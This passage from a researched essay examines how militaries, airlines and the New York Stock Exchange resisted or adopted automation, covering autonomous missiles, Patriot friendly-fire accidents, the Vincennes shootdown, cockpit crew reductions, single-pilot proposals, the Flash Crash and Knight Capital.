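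McGrath's preferred remedy was a datalink that would let a crew update the missile in flight. The Navy's newer Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile has one. In the manufacturer's video, which Scharre describes, a sailor picks a particular enemy ship, and if jamming cuts the link, the missile uses its own sensors to find that ship again. The missile does a good deal by itself, including steering around threats, but a person chooses the target.

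### LOCAAS

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small jet-powered munition for finding tanks and other vehicles. An aircraft or rocket launcher would send it to an area, where it could search for about 30 minutes. It scanned the ground with a laser radar, and software determined whether an object was a target. Finding vehicles this way was harder than finding enemy radars, which can be detected by their transmissions.

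The engineers knew that false alarms were a danger in a wide search. *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, a programme slide from the late 1990s kept by the Federation of American Scientists, lists advanced recognition software as a requirement for limiting them. The developers later tested a more restrained version, with an operator in the loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a flight of more than 40 nautical miles in which this version searched for targets and reported them.

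The programme ended before the munition entered service. Project Airframe's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System*, a weak source, reports that the programme spent about $150 million and planned a price of $30,000 per munition. If that price is right, the fear of wasting an expensive missile can't have been a strong objection. The concern about false alarms and the addition of an operator suggest that risk mattered, but they don't show who ended the programme or why, so LOCAAS is poor evidence of institutional resistance.

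### The X-47B

The X-47B was an experimental jet that the Navy flew between 2011 and 2015. It was the first uncrewed aircraft to take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, and the first to refuel autonomously in the air. It carried no weapons or targeting sensors. It was autonomous only in how it flew, which made it very different from a missile that picks its own target.

In the early 2000s the Navy, the Air Force and DARPA worked together on an uncrewed jet that would jam and bomb enemy air defences. The Pentagon ended the joint programme in 2006, when defence budgets were growing quickly, and the Navy went on alone. In 2011 and 2012 internal memoranda cut the Navy's plan back from a stealthy strike aircraft to a surveillance drone. The Navy eventually ended up with the MQ-25, a tanker that refuels crewed fighters.

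Scharre blames the culture of the services for the Navy's choice of a tanker over the strike drone that members of Congress were pressing for. The Navy made that choice even though Chinese anti-ship missiles outrange the carrier's crewed fighters and an uncrewed aircraft can stay in the air much longer than one with a pilot. His earlier article, *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (Scharre, 2014), attributes such choices to professional identity and cites psychological research in which people ignored information that might have set them against a group they depended on. The services accepted robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal but seldom for the work that defines a fighter pilot or an infantryman.

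Scharre also notes that officers resisted uncrewed weapons even when a person would control every use of force, which distrust of autonomy can't explain. But he infers the Navy's motive from its decisions, and the practical merits of a tanker could also explain those. A tanker extends the reach of fighters the Navy already owns, and carrying fuel is an easier first job for a new kind of aircraft than penetrating air defences. Scharre does not prove that rivalry with crewed aircraft caused the change of plan, but the explanation is plausible and better supported here than for the Tomahawk or LOCAAS.

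### How Patriot became automatic

Militaries set aside this kind of reluctance for air defence because incoming missiles leave so little time to respond. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defences that could fire without human approval while a person supervised and could intervene, according to Scharre and Horowitz. By Lindsay's reasoning in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the task also suits automation better than most fighting, because everyone agrees that a ballistic missile heading for a barracks should be stopped.

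In semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little to hit by mistake at that altitude, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted almost any risk, but Patriot had to work lower down, among aircraft.

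Early studies found that Patriot's automatic logic was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Because of this, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984. That restriction lasted until the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq began firing Scud ballistic missiles. Crews in semi-automatic mode could not keep up with the Scuds, so they switched to automatic.

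Patriot's most lethal failure in that war came when it did not fire at a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error in the software that grew worse the longer the computer ran. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, reports that technicians already knew of the error and had written a repair. They had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

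There were also anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. The Army nevertheless came home delighted with the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble, and he tried and failed to persuade the people who designed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

### The British Tornado

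In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Coalition aircraft carried an IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder, which answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened next.

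A nearby Patriot battery was operating without its full communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery, so it had a poor picture of the air traffic around it. It had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Either signal might have identified the Tornado.

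As the Tornado began to descend, its path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no answer and had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited a little, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

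The US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defence" and within the rules. According to the Ministry, the crew launched the missile, so a person approved this shot, but that person had little to go on except the machine's classification and had learned to trust it.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look at each target. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Two days after this first accident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy battery and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

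On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such ghost tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. At battalion headquarters, the officer in charge of the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order removed the one thing preventing a launch. An interceptor flew towards where the missile should have been, and its seeker found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

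The official summary suggests instead that the headquarters staff meant to fire. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command wrote that they "had to quickly launch a countermissile". If they did mean to fire, their main error was believing that a false track was real. If Hawley is right, the officer also forgot, or never knew, what the order would do. Commanders had added the standby rule for safety, to a system whose automatic mode gave operators few other ways to intervene, but in Hawley's version the rule made an ordinary order dangerous.

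Hawley writes that an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the shot, although Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can arrive before permission is given, but Iraq fired no more of them at areas that Patriot was defending, which Hawley considers lucky.

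### What Patriot achieved and what the Army changed

In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles killed anyone or did any damage. Nobody knows how many people they would have killed otherwise, but a single Scud killed 28 people at Dhahran in 1991, while Patriot's two mistaken shots in 2003 killed three airmen. Keeping the system out of the war, or insisting on slow human approval for every shot, could easily have led to more deaths than it prevented.

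The board's figures also show why the mistakes were so hard to avoid. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate classifier will produce a worrying share of false targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot's error rate was low, at roughly one friendly aircraft shot down per 20,000 flights. But it had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so two of its eleven engagements were against its own side.

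The board concluded that a largely automatic way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, was ill suited to the war. It recommended giving operators more control, improving the batteries' links to other air defences and repairing the encrypted IFF system. That system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, but the Pentagon had not fixed it, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to do so.

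The Army added checks before firing, rehearsed situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's output. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. In Hawley's experience, similar errors kept appearing in operational tests whenever events departed from the script. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its rules require.

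### The *Vincennes*

A person in the loop can make a terrible mistake even with correct data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while pursuing Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis air-defence system could automate everything from tracking to firing. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

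The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The system's altitude readings correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. The inquiry blamed human error under stress, particularly the crew's tendency to fit the evidence to an attack they already expected.

Ding places more of the blame on the design. The display gave altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings during a battle to find out. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued furiously in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, and lost. A later reconstruction suggests that Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and passed its old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about the old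 number would have heard that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft. Someone may also have read out the shrinking distance to the airliner as if it were altitude.

None of these explanations is certain, but each helps make sense of the inquiry's finding by showing how the system could have held the correct information while its operators received something wrong. The *Vincennes* case therefore suggests that human approval protects people only if the person approving can see and understand what the system has detected. It is a poor example of a machine choosing the wrong target.

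Four decades of using Aegis have not removed the problem, because real attacks are rare and each generation of operators has little experience when it first faces one. In December 2024, after months of Houthi attacks on American ships, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy jet that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. The strike group learned of the error partly from a radio call saying "Stop shooting at us." The admiral who reviewed the inquiry wanted dozens of Navy units and commands to read it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

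### Whether refusal prevented similar accidents

Patriot's record suggests how autonomous attack missiles might have gone wrong. Shipping lanes, like the sky over Iraq, are full of things that nobody should hit, and a missile's software may mistake one of them for its target. Judging by the Tomahawk simulation, 20 missiles fired into similar waters would have hit about one neutral ship on average.

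But the Navy owned the missile for 12 years and never fired it in combat. Merchant crews were safe because officers did not want to launch it, and they would probably have kept refusing if it had stayed in service. Retiring it may therefore have prevented no accidents. A Patriot crew has much less freedom to hold fire, because waiting can get the crew killed. Accidents with defensive weapons are therefore a poor guide to how often attack weapons would have caused accidents.

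Israel's Harpy would be a better comparison. It can circle for two and a half hours and attacks any enemy radar it finds, without a person's approval. Israel has sold it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Even if Harpy had never attacked a wrong target, that would be weak evidence about LOCAAS, because a transmitting radar is much easier to recognise than a silent vehicle. The number of people LOCAAS would have killed by mistake is unknown. The change of plan after the X-47B probably prevented few accidents of this kind, because a strike version could have flown itself while a person chose the targets.

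Refusing these weapons did little harm, partly through luck. After retiring the anti-ship Tomahawk, the Navy relied for years on the Harpoon missile, which had a range of only 67 nautical miles, but it did not have to fight the Soviet fleet. The disadvantage of choosing a tanker over a strike drone would become clear only in a war with an enemy such as China.

### Judgement or accident

McGrath would probably reject the idea that the Navy's reluctance was an accidental safeguard. On this view, commanders want weapons they can control because a missile that may hit the wrong ship is ineffective as well as dangerous. The Tomahawk's history supports this, and resistance in that case was mostly good judgement. McGrath had specific objections and a remedy ("You've got to talk to the missile"), and the Navy accepted a new long-range missile that operators could communicate with.

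Patriot shows how unreliable the same judgement can be. The Army at first distrusted automatic mode, with good reason, but it gave up that distrust under attack and then mistook success against Scuds for proof that the system could tell friend from foe. It became cautious again only after three airmen had been killed. Commanders' judgement of whether a weapon is safe is useful evidence when they distrust it, but much weaker evidence when they trust it.

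Part of the Tomahawk's safeguard was accidental after all. McGrath was reluctant to waste an expensive missile that the ship might need the next day, and this reluctance protected merchant sailors even though it had nothing to do with them. That protection would disappear if missiles became cheaper. Scharre points out that a drone that can return unused removes the problem of waste, and a very cheap munition nearly does.

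Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that it is now feasible to build a munition that flies to an area and searches for, say, Russian tanks. The War Zone's *U.S. Military's LUCAS Kamikaze Drone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* reports that the American military has already used LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, in combat and plans to add software that lets groups of the drones work together. The software brings the ability to choose targets closer, but it does not mean that LUCAS will choose its own.

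The refusals of the 1990s therefore seem to have delayed these weapons rather than prevented them. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the first of these weapons should make fewer mistakes than LOCAAS would have. But commanders have had no practice supervising them during the delay, and the Army's failures with Patriot were as much in training and supervision as in the software.

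## Airline cockpits: from three crew members to two, and the dispute over one

Missile crews face real attacks too rarely to get much practice. Civil aviation should offer better evidence about handing work to machines, because airlines make millions of flights a year and public investigators study their serious accidents. Pilots' unions have twice opposed plans to fly airliners with fewer people in the cockpit. They lost the dispute over the flight engineer in 1981, but so far they are winning the one over flights with only one pilot at the controls during cruise.

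### What replaced the flight engineer

In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) trace the flight engineer's job back to mechanics who flew with Pan American in the 1930s and made repairs at remote airfields. From 1948 an American rule required an engineer on airliners with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Most manufacturers and airlines had opposed a third crew member. The airlines argued that domestic flights no longer needed an engineer to make repairs, control engine power or monitor fuel.

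The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to judge crew size by workload. It soon approved the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. In a three-person cockpit, the engineer controlled systems such as fuel, electricity and cabin pressure from a separate panel. Designers of two-pilot jets simplified those systems, made them run and monitor themselves, and put the remaining controls within the pilots' reach. For the 757 and 767, Boeing planned to add more digital computers and electronic displays. The unions replied that much of the engineer's work had passed to the pilots, who now also had to watch the automation.

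The dispute reached a crisis in August 1980, when the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected, and an agreement to hold an inquiry into the decision averted a walkout, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *For the record (4)*. President Reagan appointed three people to conduct it: a NASA pilot, an Air Force general, and John McLucas, a former head of the FAA.

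### What the task force weighed

Most advocates of a third crew member said the engineer provided an extra safety margin in difficult moments, though they did not call two-pilot jets unsafe. They said the engineer could watch for other aircraft, handle interruptions and help if a pilot collapsed. They also thought the automation was less reliable than its makers claimed, and complained that the FAA's tests had counted physical tasks but not mental effort. ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary.

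Manufacturers and airlines answered that an engineer with little to do gets bored and distracts the pilots. They added that if the engineer collapsed, a pilot might have to leave the controls to work the engineer's panel.

The task force examined 230 accidents on American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Accident investigators had named a crew member's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

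| Accidents on American passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-member crews | Three-member crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 account for most of it. The last row favours three-member crews, but those crews' flights were longer. Since most accidents happen near airports, the task force gave more weight to departures. The best comparison was the 737, which some airlines flew with two people and others with three. It showed no significant difference either.

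Some evidence did support the unions. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, two-member crews described straying from their assigned altitude more often. The task force also looked at near-collisions that three-member crews noticed in time to take evasive action. The third member saw the other aircraft first in 37 percent of them. That is close to the one in three expected by chance, and it doesn't show that the pilots would have missed the aircraft. The task force set these reports aside because nobody had verified them and the accident rates showed no matching difference.

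McLucas and colleagues unanimously concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. They expected the same of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. They called two-member crews "at least as safe" as three-member crews, which goes a little beyond their data. The safety records of the two crew sizes were statistically indistinguishable, but with only 74 crew-related accidents, a small benefit from the third person could have gone unnoticed.

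### The record of two-pilot jets

Almost every new jet airliner since then has had a two-pilot cockpit. American airlines had no fatal crash of a passenger jet between August 2006 and January 2025, although one passenger died in 2018 when an engine broke apart in flight. Nearly all their jets flew with two pilots during that period. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group that now campaigns to keep the second pilot, calls aviation the safest transport system in history.

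This record makes it very unlikely that removing the engineer made flying much more dangerous. It can't show that the change made flying safer, because engines, navigation, collision warnings and training all improved in the same decades. Later accident rates don't allow a fair comparison either, because the remaining three-person jets were getting old. The American run ended when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington. The unions had wanted a third crew member to help prevent collisions by watching for other aircraft, but one accident can't show whether that would have helped.

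Resistance to two-person crews kept a third person in United's 737 cockpits for more than a decade. The airline paid the extra wages, and the accident data contain no evidence that the delay prevented or caused deaths.

### The European study of one pilot in cruise

The second dispute began when aircraft manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. European rules require two pilots on all airline jets, and long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. The manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots these long flights need.

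EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared the proposal with today's two-pilot flying in scenarios ranging from a routine handover to a fire. The study drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and waking up. According to EASA, the other, in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024, measured workload, awareness and decision-making in normal flight and after failures. The plan was for a pilot to be alone for 150 minutes. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

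Incapacitation was the hardest problem. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could match a human colleague at noticing this. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Fatigue makes this worse. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Sleepiness is already common with two pilots. In a survey of 7,200 pilots for the European Cockpit Association, 76 percent reported a microsleep on duty in the previous month, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026). The association has an interest in the result, and tired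 pilots may have been more likely to respond. The figure could also support either side of the dispute, since the proposal would give pilots more chances to sleep but leave the pilot on duty alone.

The sleeping pilot is a poor backup in an emergency. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, and pilots in the experiments found it unrealistic to stay out of decisions for a fixed recovery period. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask before losing useful consciousness.

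The results on workload were mixed. Pilots coped easily with normal cruise, but some became very busy during a complex failure. Crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without a preceding rest period, but this is less reassuring because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

The effect of losing cross-checking was clearer. During a simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. The pilots noticed the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace such checks. They also noted that healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, but the lone pilot could not leave the seat.

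The researchers concluded that nobody could currently show the proposal to be as safe as two-pilot flying. This doesn't establish that it would cause accidents. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, so they could not judge how well these would work.

EASA accepted the conclusion and said it matched expectations, although Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, called the agency's response a change of heart. EASA paused work on rules for reduced crews until cockpits have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, as AVweb reported in *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. EASA wants airlines to use this "smart cockpit" on ordinary two-pilot flights first. Airbus was expected to continue its research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification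 efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

In late 2026 the two-pilot rule was still in force. EASA was working on its first rules for AI in aviation, and in June it had extended its guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) also describes an AI assistant that helps crews compare options. The assistant's maker says the pilot still makes the decisions.

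### The arguments for and against

Manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already fly on autopilot for most of the cruise. The lone pilot would also have automatic collision avoidance and an automatic emergency descent, and could wake the other pilot if the work became too much. One pilot already flies alone while the other naps or uses the toilet, so they see the proposal as an extension of existing practice.

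Airlines that support flying with fewer pilots hope to save money. Rutten and colleagues doubted they would unless regulators also let crews work longer hours. They found no sign of such a plan, which is hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' aim of using fewer pilots on long flights. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training.

ALPA bases its case on monitoring and workload. Its white paper, as summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, calls single-pilot flying "a risk not worth taking". The union relies heavily on a NASA and FAA simulator study that compared three arrangements: two pilots on duty, one on duty with another resting, and one pilot alone. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the resting pilot wore a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the flight. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* reports that single pilots dropped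 tasks, used checklists less and faced an "unacceptable" workload. Those results concern a pilot with no colleague aboard, so they are stronger evidence against single-pilot flights than against the plan for cruise.

ALPA also estimates that when pilots intervene after a malfunction, 99.9994 percent of cases end without an accident, and it credits this to teams of at least two pilots. But almost all airliners carry at least two, so the figure can't show how often one pilot would have been enough.

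The unions have used many of the same arguments in both disputes, but the evidence is very different. By 1981 two-pilot jets had made more than 19 million departures in the United States, partly because resistance had been uneven and some airlines had gone ahead while others waited. The plan for one pilot in cruise has no comparable record. It would also remove more protection, because two pilots could still check each other without the engineer, while a pilot flying alone would have only the automation as a check.

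### Why competition has not ended the resistance

Competitive pressure has had little effect on the dispute over single-pilot flying, probably because certification binds every airline alike. Until a regulator allows such flights, no airline can save on wages by moving first, and none falls behind its rivals by waiting. A fatal accident with one pilot at the controls would bring a public investigation, and the airline would have to explain why a second pilot wasn't there. Other airlines would suffer too if passengers lost confidence in flying.

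In the first dispute, the FAA had approved the 737 for two pilots, but ALPA won a third crew member at several airlines through bargaining and arbitration. Those agreements ended one by one. Frontier's pilots accepted two-person crews in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over the issue in 1977, and two years later a presidential board settled the strike in favour of two pilots. By 1981 only United and Western still flew the 737 with three. Union resistance alone would therefore probably not keep the second pilot in the cockpit for long if regulators approved single-pilot flights. An authority that let some airlines switch first would create the kind of pressure that overcame resistance on the New York Stock Exchange's trading floor.

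Nobody can say how many accidents the delay has prevented, because there is no record of passenger flights under the proposal. The delay probably causes few deaths, since flying with two pilots is already very safe. During the wait, EASA's plan also lets airlines learn something about how the new systems fail while a second pilot is still awake in the cockpit.

EASA's caution is a deliberate safeguard that can end if the systems are shown to be safe. The unions' opposition doesn't depend on such proof. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign, and its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* cites a resolution that commits the federation to oppose any future cut in crew requirements. ALPA was more flexible about the third crew member in 1981.

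## The New York Stock Exchange floor and electronic trading

A rule once protected the slow, manual trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) from faster rivals, just as certification protects cautious airlines from competition. Regulators removed that protection in 2005, and by late 2009 most trading in NYSE-listed stocks had moved elsewhere.

### How the floor worked

Each stock had a fixed post on the floor and a specialist, a dealer responsible for orderly trading in it. Brokers came to the post to buy or sell for clients, often filling large orders a little at a time to avoid moving the price. The specialist matched buyers with sellers and, when one side was missing, traded with the specialist firm's own money. If sellers far outnumbered buyers, the specialist could take time to look for more buyers or, with a floor official's permission, halt trading in the stock.

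Members depended on this system for their living, and they also believed that human judgement steadied prices. Exchange officials still argue that the floor reduces volatility and produces fairer prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, although the number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred over a few decades.

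A rule against "trade-throughs" sheltered the NYSE floor from faster electronic markets. It generally stopped one market from trading a stock at a worse price than another market was displaying. The rule covered manual quotes, so an electronic market that could fill an order almost instantly had to respect a price on the floor that took much longer to obtain and might have changed by the time an order arrived.

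The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ended the protection of manual quotes with Regulation NMS. The NYSE began offering fully automated access to its quotes in October 2006. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) gives figures from before and after the change.

| Trading in NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
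| NYSE's average time to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The first and third rows suggest that the NYSE's own volume fell only from about 1.7 billion shares a day to 1.5 billion. Its rivals took almost all of the growth in trading. Earlier automation would probably not have preserved the exchange's old market share, because by 2009 no exchange handled more than a fifth of U.S. stock trading. But once slow quotes lost their protection, members could no longer keep the manual floor without driving customers away.

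### What automation did to trading costs

Investors who want to trade immediately pay the spread, which is the gap between the lowest price at which they can buy and the highest price at which they can sell. If electronic trading narrows spreads, investors lose money every year that resistance delays it.

The NYSE automated in steps, which had different effects. Until 2003, specialists published their best quotes by hand. The exchange then automated this task a few stocks at a time. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used the gradual rollout to separate the effect of the change from other influences. They found that spreads narrowed, particularly for large companies.

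The larger change of 2006 had the opposite effect on spreads. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) found that faster execution widened them, because people offering to trade were more likely to deal with someone better informed, but that prices became more efficient. An earlier paper, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, found less cooperation among floor traders and more short-lived volatility. One reading is that software did the specialist's clerical work better but did not replace some of the value of dealing in person on the floor.

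The pandemic provided another test when the NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared affected stocks with others and found that spreads and pricing errors grew. The University at Buffalo (2023) put the increase in pricing errors at 2 to 6 percent. *Vestigial Tails*, however, found that the auction that sets each day's closing price improved while the floor was shut. Floor brokers could submit and cancel orders in that auction later than everyone else, so other traders had incomplete information.

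The evidence from other countries is more favourable to automation. Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2015), in *International Evidence on Algorithmic Trading*, studied 42 markets between 2001 and 2011. On average, algorithmic trading made it easier to buy and sell and made prices more efficient, but it also increased short-term volatility.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, worries about European debt had already pushed American shares down when, at 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large companies. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), who worked on the SEC's investigation, described what happened next. The selling algorithm had no limit on price or time, so it sold contracts faster than buyers could absorb them. Outstanding offers to buy shrank from about 100,000 contracts that morning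 to about 1,000, and the E-mini fell 5 percent in five minutes. American prosecutors later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with sell orders meant to mislead other traders.

Software at the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market then paused trading for five seconds, and the price rebounded afterwards. The E-mini trades only on that exchange, so the pause stopped all trading in it at once.

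Shares had no equivalent. When a stock's price moved sharply, the NYSE switched it from automatic trading to a slower manual auction, to give buyers time to arrive. This was a remnant of the floor, but other markets kept trading the same stocks and could bypass the NYSE's quotes during the auction. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the futures and stock market regulators, found that bids for the consulting firm Accenture dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest American companies, fell 36 percent in three and a half minutes.

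More than 7,400 trades took place at five cents or less. The sellers had sold into "stub quotes", token bids that dealers posted to meet their duty to quote a price but did not expect to trade on. Most prices recovered within minutes. Exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60 percent away from the price at 2:40, but they did not cancel sales of Procter & Gamble at its lowest price.

The TRADE described a widespread view that the NYSE had made the fall worse, and the exchange's chief operating officer acknowledged that its slow auctions could send orders to markets with few buyers. InvestmentNews' *Biggest loser in May 6 plunge?* noted that the regulators' preliminary report contained no such finding. The report also recorded the opposite view, that the auctions drew in buyers. Traders told the SEC that the auctions had not stopped them from trading elsewhere, though some took the number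 of auctions as a sign of trouble. The NYSE clearly failed to stop the fall, but nobody has shown that the exchange made it worse.

Berman put more weight on the trading firms' own caution. Many had automatic limits that halted their trading in extreme conditions, and their staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. The firms stopped at different times and left sellers with almost nobody to sell to. When Procter & Gamble was down 23 percent, buy orders for it across the whole market totaled less than $25 million. Uncoordinated caution can therefore cause harm even when, as here, each firm has good reason to stop.

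An exchange that slows down alone has little effect on the overall pace of trading, because traders can send their orders to other markets. Similarly, an AI developer that pauses while its rivals continue has little effect on the pace of the whole field. A rule that applies to every market prevents traders from avoiding the slowdown by sending their orders elsewhere.

### Limits that apply to every market

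Within weeks of the crash, regulators and exchanges agreed on such a rule. If a stock moved 10 percent in five minutes, all markets had to pause trading in it. The rule first covered stocks in the S&P 500 and soon expanded to about 1,000 large companies and some exchange-traded funds, which had fallen sharply in the crash. It paused trading in about a dozen stocks in its first few months.

Regulators later replaced it with a system called limit-up/limit-down, which sets a band around each stock's recent price and bars all markets from trading outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading pauses on every market, but the stock can recover without a pause if buyers return quickly. The band also prevents a sale at one cent unless the stock is already trading near that price.

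A separate rule halts the entire market when prices fall far enough. Regulators introduced it after the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987. It did not take effect during the Flash Crash because the broad market had not fallen by 10 percent, the lowest threshold at the time. Regulators later lowered that threshold to 7 percent, and the rule stopped American stock trading four times in March 2020. Those halts gave traders time to think, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

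### Knight Capital

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule on pre-trade controls, because limits on prices do not stop a firm from ruining itself. The rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that block mistaken orders, and orders beyond the firm's financial limits, before they reach the market. It took effect in July 2011. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American stock trading, reviewed its systems and concluded that it complied.

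The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong at Knight. The firm was preparing for an NYSE programme for small investors' orders that would start on 1 August 2012. The SEC had approved the programme only four weeks earlier, though it did not blame the failure on haste. A technician copied new code to the servers that sent Knight's orders to market but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

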